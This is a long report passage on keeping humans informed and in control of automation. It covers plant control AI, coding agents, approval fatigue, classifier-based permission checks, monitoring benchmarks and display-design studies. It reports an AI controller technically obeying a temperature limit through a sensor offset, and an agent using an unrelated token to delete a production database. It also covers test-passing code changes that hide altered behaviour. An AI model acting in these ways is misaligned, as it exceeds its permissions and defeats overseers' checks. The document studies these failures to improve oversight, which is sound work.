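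Little is public about the system's use since then. Google reports that in 2025 its data centres used about 9 watts on cooling and other overheads for every 100 watts of computing, but this figure does not show how much AI contributed. It is also unclear what kind of AI the 2018 system used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning, citing the lack of a public primary source. However, a paper by DeepMind, Google and the building-services company Trane describes its reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

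That paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), provides the best evidence on savings. The researchers tested the AI on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building for three months each. In one method, they alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller, and they compared hours with similar weather and demand. They had tuned the rules beforehand, which made that controller harder to beat.

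| System | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months, in energy per unit of cooling | The sites' own past performance |
| University campus, 2022 | 9% of cooling-plant energy | Rule-based control |
| Mixed-use building, 2022 | 13% of cooling-plant energy | Rule-based control |
| Yokkaichi, 2023 | 40% of the steam used to maintain the level | Manual control |

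The figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. Comparing results with past performance is also weaker evidence than comparing alternate days, because equipment and demand may have changed since.

### Writing down what the AI may not do

People who no longer approve each action have to set limits instead, and Luo and colleagues found this difficult. Their AI chose 12 settings at a time, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run, subject to 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on the resulting conditions. The software could always obey the limits on settings, such as a maximum for a chiller. The limits on conditions included some on future water temperatures, which it could obey only if its predictions were right.

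Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. They had never needed to state their knowledge so precisely. Some of the limits set for the AI conflicted, which left it no permitted action, so control returned to the rule-based controller. Other limits banned actions that the rule-based controller took routinely. The engineers discovered these mistakes by examining the AI's decisions afterwards, so the people who set the limits also had to review the results.

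A limit also works only if the sensor that measures it is accurate. At one site, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading in the pipe to exactly 45°F. This saved energy and was harmless if the pipe's thermometer was correct. If that thermometer was reading 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F and the AI was breaking the limit while appearing to obey it. Only a third thermometer could show which of the two was correct.

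The AI in these buildings switched itself off if it went too far past a limit or found no permitted action, and either company could also turn it off. It could not restart until a person flipped a switch. This is safer than the arrangement in the Australian mine where two haul trucks drove off as soon as the reason for stopping disappeared.

### What people lose when advice becomes control

Yokogawa distinguishes AI that suggests target values to a person, AI that enters them into a conventional controller, and AI that moves the valves directly. The system at Yokkaichi moves the valves, while the one in the buildings Luo and colleagues studied mostly set targets for existing controllers. The operator's work changes in much the same way in both cases.

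| Task | With AI advice | With AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and entering each setting | Operator | AI |
| Catching a bad decision | Operator, before it takes effect | Automatic checks beforehand, or the operator afterwards |
| Deciding what the AI may do | People | People |
| Watching for faults and stopping the AI | Operator | Operator |
| Running the process without the AI | Operator or conventional automation | Operator or conventional automation |

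Operators who receive advice from an AI can compare it with what they would have done, which gives them practice and tests the AI, as long as they still think before accepting. Direct control removes that routine comparison. The operators at Yokkaichi made such comparisons for six months, but anyone who has joined since 2022 may never have made one.

The last row of the table looks the same in both columns, but the work it describes is harder with AI control. When the AI is stopped, Google's cooling returns to rules that can run it without a person. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never managed the two valves, so operators who stop the AI presumably have to adjust them by hand again. They may be out of practice after more than four years, a problem Bainbridge warned about. If the plant works in eight-hour shifts, running one shift a month by hand would lose about 1 per cent of the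 steam saving, which seems worthwhile to keep the skill.

Operators also need to know when the AI is nearing the limit of what it can correct. A steady liquid level is a poor guide because, as Bainbridge noted, a controller can mask a growing fault by correcting for it. Valve positions are more informative. If a valve has to open further every week to hold the same level, an alarm at 80 per cent open would give operators time to investigate.

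The AI's calculations could provide other warnings. Luo and colleagues' system used ten neural networks and stayed further from its limits when their predictions disagreed. It also considered up to 100,000 possible actions in each cycle and removed those that would break a limit. Operators who saw the number of remaining actions fall from, for example, 40,000 to 50 could learn that the AI was about to give up control. The paper describes these quantities as inputs to the AI's decisions, not as information shown to operators.

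The savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy demand, probably because the equipment was running close to its capacity, which left the AI fewer choices. A cooling failure would also become serious soonest in these conditions.

### The agencies' guidance of December 2025

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in such systems. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", that is, for protecting people and property from the equipment.

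It advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Operators should be able to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance or safety must become before they do so. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

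The guidance also warns that staff may lose their manual skills. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, which might reveal an inaccurate thermometer. It also advises plants to add the AI's possible failures, and how to bypass it, to their existing emergency procedures.

The main weakness of the guidance is that the term "human in the loop" is too broad. It could mean approving every action, which Google's operators had already found too laborious when they worked from recommendations. But the guidance also suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention, which would let an AI act alone most of the time. Companies could therefore follow the advice with very different amounts of supervision. The guidance also sets no numerical thresholds, although the same ones could hardly suit dams, refineries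 and power stations.

### What companies have not published

As at Yokkaichi, AI sets the controls without approval at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. Preferred Networks (2023), a Japanese AI company, announced that its AI had been running a butadiene unit there since January 2023. A second system took over a crude oil distillation unit in January 2024. According to ENEOS (2024), this system monitors 24 key factors, adjusts 13 valves at once, and is more stable and efficient than manual operation. Both announcements are more than two years old, and neither explains what operators do when they disagree with the AI.

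Data-centre operators are more cautious. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 per cent would let a properly trained AI control equipment settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025, while 71 per cent would trust it to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. These figures measure willingness, so actual use could be much lower.

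Nearly all the evidence of success comes from companies with a commercial interest in the systems. Yokogawa sells the Yokkaichi system and sponsored Control Global's article about it, and ENEOS and Preferred Networks plan to sell theirs. The study of the two buildings has the strongest design, but its authors worked for the companies that built the system. Donnellan and colleagues report that few data-centre operators have experience with specialised AI, and that those that do are reluctant to share results with competitors. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that the published savings may be a poor guide to what other sites would save.

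The long runs are only limited evidence of safety. If failures happen at random and a system runs for some time without one, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three failures in the same length of time. For the 840-hour trial, this is one failure every 12 days. Even four years without a failure would be consistent with one every 16 months. By comparison, the lowest failure rate that safety analysts may assume for an ordinary control system is about one every 11 years. The record is therefore far too short to justify removing the plant's other protections.

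None of these companies has published how often operators stop the AI, how often it gives up control by itself, or what happens afterwards. ENEOS Materials reports no "model-related problems" at Yokkaichi in four years, but that phrase could exclude stops caused by a faulty sensor or a nervous operator. The CISA guidance recommends logging an AI's decisions under its own identity, so a plant that followed it would have much of the data needed to count stops and handovers.

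A low override rate could mean that the AI is performing well or that operators have stopped checking it. A plant could find out which by occasionally giving operators a simulated fault and recording whether they stop the AI in time.

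## AI agents on long software and logistics tasks

At Yokkaichi the AI could move only two valves, so operators knew beforehand everything it could do. An AI agent on a developer's computer can run almost any command the computer accepts, and it chooses its commands as it works.

Such an agent combines a language model with a harness, the surrounding software that carries out the model's choices. The model itself produces only text. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how an online shop calculates delivery charges:

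1. The model writes a plan, perhaps to find the relevant code, change it and run the tests.
2. It writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the project for the word "delivery".
3. The harness checks whether the agent has permission for that action, and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user.
4. The harness adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
5. The model revises its plan if the result calls for it and writes another tool call. The cycle continues until the model produces a final summary.

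A long task can take hundreds of cycles, which may produce more text than the model can read at once. Chen and colleagues note that a harness can summarise or discard earlier steps to make the text fit, though this risks errors. The text the model reads in the fourth hour may then omit a decision from the first.

A person can enter this process at several points:

| Point of entry | Position | What the person judges |
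|---|---|---|
| Permissions and standing instructions | Limit-setter | What the agent may read, change or delete |
| The plan | Approver | The intended approach, before work starts |
| A single action | Approver | One command, often with little context |
| The live run | Monitor | Whether to interrupt |
| A question from the agent | On-call helper | The answer |
| The finished work | Reviewer | Whether to keep it, correct it or discard it |

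### How developers supervise their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and twelve worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewer asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and the researchers grouped the answers into four kinds of oversight.

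Developers did much of the oversight work before the run. Some set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Developers also planned with the agent, going through several drafts and splitting the job into pieces small enough to test separately. One stopped checking every step because it took too long, and instead had the agent work through increasingly detailed specifications.

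Developers rarely monitored the agent as it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Those who stepped in found that redirecting the agent worked badly, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly what the code did. Others let agents do as they liked on prototypes. Corrections were tiresome, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change something else, and the developer then had to review everything again. Many took shortcuts:

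- They relied on the agent's plan and on passing tests instead of checking all of the code.
- They skimmed the code, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

On a long task, an agent's plan is a doubtful record of its work. The agent writes the plan before seeing any results and may depart from it at every cycle, so the plan becomes less reliable as the run goes on. Passing tests are better evidence, but if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both.

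Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people may describe their habits as more careful than they are. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which is probably why they saw little need to watch. The time horizons METR measures have grown greatly since then. Developers may still leave a six-hour run unwatched, but they can no longer count on its output being short enough to check.

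### Choices that the user never saw

If people cannot read everything an agent does, another AI model might pick out the parts that deserve their attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures how well models do this. It has three tests of 100 examples each, all from software engineering.

SpecGAP simulates an agent filling gaps in its instructions by deleting several requirements from a task description and leaving the finished code unchanged. The checking model must then find the behaviour that the shortened description no longer covers, such as how a scoring program treats unanswered questions.

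SilentSwap keeps the description and changes the code in five places. One change might replace a check for an exact answer with a check for a similar one, so the program still reports a score, but one that measures something else. SilentSwap includes only changes that pass the project's existing tests. All 500 changes therefore show how passing tests can mislead a reviewer, but they do not show how often agents make such changes.

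FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The checking model reads the session only up to the objection and must identify the choice the user was about to question.

| Test | What the score measures | Eight models, reading the material directly | With an evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
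| SilentSwap | Explaining what changed | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Matching the user's later objection | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

The researchers' evidence graph groups related pieces of evidence and links them, so the model does not have to search the whole record. It helped most models, but the best score on FeedbackTrace barely changed.

Two other language models graded each answer by how closely it matched a reference, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a model found half of the choices. A checking model could lose marks for reporting a different choice that also deserved attention. The results are still weak for a tool that would select what people look at.

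Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into thirds by length. On average, the three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest sessions but only 42 per cent of the longest. Using the evidence graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

The researchers also added a review step to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, checks of an online service had passed only because the program reused saved responses instead of contacting the service. In all five tasks, Codex told the user about the problem only when it had the review step. However, five chosen examples cannot show how often the review would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

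### Approval fatigue

A harness can ask the user to approve each command before the agent runs it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans they see.

The 97 per cent approval rate proves little by itself, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, an approver who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 per cent. An experiment in the same publication is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command had no effect.

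Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue and resembles the complacency found in the gauge experiments. But even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. From the start, some testers may have approved requests without reading them, or read the command without understanding it.

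The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to support a change to its product. Working developers might do better. But if a developer answered 200 requests a day, one in 2,000 was dangerous, and the developer caught 5 per cent of the dangerous ones, they would stop one dangerous command about every 200 working days, after approving some 40,000 requests.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses an AI classifier that judges each action before it runs. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People would have added little as a backup, since testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so the two checks were not independent.

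In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the user mainly steps in when needed. Many users had already stopped approving actions, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. For these users, the classifier adds a check where there was none. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

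An earlier account, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up does not authorise an agent to delete everything that looks old.

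### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code before that change. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

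Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring. That is plausible, but the change is partly a result of how approvals work, since people who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have switched approvals off must interrupt it. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In 32 per cent of them, users were giving missing context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupted to give context or corrections in about three turns out of 100. The data do not show how many errors they missed.

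Most turns were short enough for a person to watch easily, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A person probably can't keep watching for that long when nothing seems to need attention.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Most commonly, it stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions are useful, but an agent, like a robotaxi, can ask only about problems it detects.

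### The deletion of PocketOS's database

In late April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched the company's code and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task.

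The token gave access to Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domains and did not know that it could also delete live data, its founder explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent therefore had far wider permissions than anyone had intended.

Railway's API did not require confirmation before deleting the volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The founder alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the volume was already gone.

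An approval request might not have prevented the deletion. The published command contains an instruction to delete a volume and a string of letters and digits that identifies it, but does not show whether the volume held test data or the live database. A developer who thought the agent was working on the test copy could reasonably have approved the command, and would have needed to look up the identifier to discover the mistake.

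Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed them too. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover on its own was three months old, and the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway eventually restored the data. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the system treated the agent's request like any other request with a valid token.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. That statement is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect what led to the action. The founder put more weight on the token's broad permissions, the missing confirmation and the location of the backups, all of which people could change.

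Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both. This change did more than a faster supervisor could have, since the founder's ten-minute reaction was far too slow to stop an immediate deletion but would now leave more than 47 hours to spare.

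### Deciding which actions need approval

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people's attention should go to actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, that involve high uncertainty, or that affect someone other than the user. Anthropic's auto mode follows a similar idea:

| Kind of action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | The harness allows it |
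| Editing files inside the project | The harness allows it, because developers can see and undo the change |
| Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services | The classifier allows or blocks it |
| Further work after repeated blocks | The harness asks a person |

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions could remove most approval requests. In Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, people would review 8 of every 1,000 actions, few enough to examine properly.

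But the estimate came from a model that was given each action in isolation, and whether an action is reversible often depends on the system that receives it. At Railway, a deletion made through the website could be undone, while the same deletion made through the API took effect immediately. Classifying actions by name would have put both in the same class. Companies therefore have to test the undo function and the backups before they count an action as safe.

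Public documents reveal little about how well products do this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly showed the tools through which an agent acts, 6 the placement of checkpoints, and 2 a way to recover from a wrong action. They chose documents with unusually detailed descriptions, so typical ones may reveal even less. However, a company can have controls that it has not described.

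In 2026, agents in factories and supply chains mostly do coordination work, such as comparing orders with stock, asking carriers for arrival times or proposing new delivery dates. They send unusual cases to a planner. Such work is still a small part of what agents do. Software development accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and no other field exceeded a few per cent.

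An AI agent can check stock or draft a purchase order without approval, since neither commits the company to anything. Sending the order commits money and perhaps space on a lorry. The company needs to limit the agent's total spending as well as the size of each order. Otherwise, an agent that may spend up to £5,000 per order could place ten orders of £4,900 for the same part if the supplier's confirmations arrive late.

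Referring unusual cases to people works well only while those cases are rare. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 shipments a day and refers 2 per cent of them to a planner, who spends five minutes on each. The planner then has 40 cases a day, which take a little over three hours. If a port closes and the share rises to 30 per cent, the planner has 50 hours of work in one day. As in the San Francisco blackout, making one decision for all the affected cases would help more than handling them one at a time.

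### Responsibility in teams of agents

Developers can also divide a long task among several agents, which raises the question of who checks the combined work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed the project and eight wrote the code. All nine used the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to reduce the cost. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each to meet the first target. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each,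 the average cost would be $1,445.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a different task, keeping misinformation out of a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform.

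Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in a team tended to stay within their own parts of the job. They were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had discovered this. Statistically accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

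Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the managing agent to write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with authority to change any file.

The study used only Claude models. It also treated the single agent's compromise as the standard, although the teams' programs were cheaper to run, as they were instructed to be. Even with these limits, the finding matters to anyone who reviews a team's output. A program can pass the tests for each of its eight parts and still miss most sepsis cases, so the reviewer should ask for a test of the complete program on realistic data.

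### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight of agents undermines itself: "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument depends on several premises, some with stronger evidence than others.

Good oversight requires sustained attention, an up-to-date understanding of the task and expert knowledge. The PocketOS command supports this, because an approver without that knowledge could not have told which database it would delete.

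Attention may also decline as people supervise. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is direct evidence of this, although they were paid to do a stranger's task. In usage data, however, experienced users interrupt more often than new ones. Users also reject many plans, so they evidently still exercise judgement when a request contains something worth judging.

The premise that people's skills fade over months of use has much less support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Essay writing is a different task, and a measurement taken during the work cannot show that anyone has lost a skill. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues (Samir Passi is an author on both papers), but a developer who feels distant from an agent's code can still be an excellent programmer.

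The pilots who kept their hand skills but lost some of the thinking needed for manual flying are a closer comparison, and their case makes the premise plausible. If the premise is true, many people are exposed. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

Even then, oversight might not be the cause, because developers who stop writing code may lose skill whether they spend the saved time supervising an agent or in meetings. A better approval screen would not help in either case. Regular programming without AI would, and Mitchell and colleagues include it among their proposals.

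They also argue that current products make the problem worse by asking for too many approvals and doing too little to help users understand the work. Auto mode removes most of these approvals, but it also gives users fewer occasions to look at what the agent is doing.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss three opposing views:

- **The effects are modest and people will adapt,** as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference is real, but it does not show that the effects are large.
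- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They agree that these are necessary. But a tired person may not read an explanation, and a wrong explanation can make a bad action more convincing. Tools also cannot shorten a shift or change a productivity target.
- **Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's approvals would teach models to satisfy inattentive approvers. The reply is weaker against training methods that do not depend on such approvals.

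A company with many developers could test the disputed premise that oversight erodes skill mainly by replacing practice. It could randomly choose half of them to work one day a week without agents for a year, then have everyone look for planted errors in the same code without AI assistance. If the premise is true, the developers who kept practising should find more of the errors.

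## Experiments on designs that keep supervisors informed

Practice can preserve a supervisor's skills, but even a skilled supervisor needs to know what the machine is doing. Researchers have tried to keep supervisors informed by changing what the machine displays, when it hands work back, how people instruct it, and whether people must think before they see its answer. Each of these designs also takes some of the supervisor's time or attention, so its benefits have to outweigh that demand.

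### Displays of the machine's plan, reasons and forecast

In human factors, a transparent display shows the supervisor how the automation is working. Many experiments use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At the first level, the display shows what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The second level adds the reasons for those actions, and the third adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. A ship's collision-avoidance system might show that it is about to turn to starboard, that a ferry on that side has right of way, and that the ship should pass 600 metres behind the ferry in about four minutes.

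*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people who directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. The agent proposed plans, some of them poor, and the participants chose between them. They chose better when they could see more of the agent's reasons and forecasts, and their workload and response times did not rise.

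Other experiments have been less consistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 of them. Transparency tended to help people who judged a machine's proposals and people who supervised a machine and sometimes took over. The benefit was unclear for people who only watched. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and some found an improvement while others found no effect. Only two found added workload. However, 12 of the 17 tested people who were not experts in the task.

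*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three simulator studies with licensed nuclear crews that help explain the mixed results. Transparency helped in the first two, where the displays showed what individual controllers and protections were doing. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the operators responded faster to disturbances and noticed more deviations in the process. In the third study, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate screens listed its past and current actions. These screens brought no benefit, and operators who had them noticed fewer deviations, perhaps because they could not follow both the plant and the automation. The third study more closely resembles the use of AI agents, which usually report their progress in a separate log.

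The time and effort supervisors need to use this information also depend on what else they are doing. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship navigators 16 traffic situations with varying amounts of information from a collision-avoidance system. More information improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload. But they took longer to understand the system's plan when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution where time is short.

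*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, reports a worse result from a US Army experiment. Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once, including steering, managing fuel and answering the radio, while software sometimes took over a task. A panel explaining the software's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and worsened their understanding of the situation. The navigators had only the collision-avoidance system to interpret, whereas the panel gave the aviators one more thing to look at.

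Supervisors must also use the reasons to check the advice, and they often don't. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues had students pick the better of two unmanned vehicles for each mission, with advice from software that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. The fuller display showed the calculation behind the advice, which students had to compare with the map to catch errors. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the calculation.

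The fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. Letting students choose when to see it did not help either. They asked for it on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission looked hard, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The first of the two experiments had 73 participants, enough to be fairly sure of detecting an effect as large as the team had found before. Together, the team's studies still show better accuracy with the fuller display, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than it first seemed. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

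An explanation given before the work starts does not distract from it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told 72 students which factors a ship-steering aid considered, including the rules of the road at sea. These students followed the aid more often, and steered more safely, than participants in an earlier study. The earlier participants had followed the aid 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. The researchers had also added the rules of the road to the aid's calculations, so the explanation may not account for all of the difference. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation made no difference.

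Some automation is better left invisible, but a display should give priority to the functions that a person may have to override. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's skids without telling the driver. It saves thousands of lives a year, and drivers do not have to correct it. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle of attack. When faulty sensors triggered MCAS on two flights, the pilots had to counteract it within minutes, but nothing in the cockpit showed that it was active, and both aircraft crashed.

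### Displays built around the physics of the process

Vicente and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, a different approach in which the display shows the limits that physics sets on the process. A conventional control-room screen shows pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. An ecological one also shows how the readings should relate to each other, as the mass balance would have done at Milford Haven.

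Heat can be treated in the same way. For water flowing steadily through a heater,

heating power in kilowatts = flow in kilograms per second × 4.2 × temperature rise in °C.

Suppose the heater reports 252 kilowatts, the flow is 2 kilograms a second and the water warms by 20°C. Each reading might look normal by itself, but the water is absorbing only 168 kilowatts. An ecological display could draw the heat supplied and the heat absorbed as two bars, so the operator would see that 84 kilowatts were missing. The heater might be weaker than it reports, heat might be escaping, or a meter might be wrong. The display would work even if its designers had not foreseen these faults, because each of them makes the bars differ in length.

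*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month experiment on a simulated heating and pumping process. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, adjusted and shut down the process, and dealt with routine and unfamiliar faults. They swapped displays at the end of the experiment. Overall, people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. But individuals differed a great deal, so a better display does not make up for every difference in ability.

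Borst, Visser and colleagues note in their own work on whether such displays help people build expertise that the participants were students. In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had still not widely adopted ecological interface design more than fifteen years after it appeared. One reason they give is a shortage of realistic studies that would show its practical benefits.

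Cost may be another reason. The heat balance needs a flow meter, two thermometers and a power reading, and a plant that lacks one must install it or estimate the missing value. Designers also have to work out the balances for every part of the plant. A faulty meter makes the display inaccurate, although the operator can at least see from the imbalance that something needs checking.

Some of an AI agent's tasks allow a check similar to conservation of mass. When an agent tidies a database without adding anything, the number of records at the start should equal the number at the end plus the number it removed by deleting or merging. If the total fell from 50,000 to 46,000 and the agent reported only 200 deletions and no mergers, a supervisor could tell without reading the agent's log that 3,800 records were unaccounted for.

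### Automation that hands work back

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work during a run. It might take over a task when the operator is overloaded, or hand one back at intervals to keep the operator involved. Johnson (2025) distinguishes it from adaptable automation, in which the operator makes the change.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested periodic manual control in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). In a flight simulation similar to the one in the 1993 gauge experiments, participants noticed few of the computer's failures for the first 40 minutes. Some of them then looked after the gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the computer took over again, they noticed significantly more of its failures than participants who had not had a manual spell. The manual spell also helped when the researchers gave it only to people who had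 been monitoring badly. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it cannot show how often an operator would need one during a 12-hour shift.

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied how much of a control task the computer did (the level) and for what share of the time (the schedule). The level mainly affected task performance and situation awareness, while the schedule mainly affected workload and how well people monitored a second task. Combining the best-performing level with the schedule that otherwise worked best did not give the best performance. Designers therefore cannot choose the level and the schedule separately and expect the benefits to add up.

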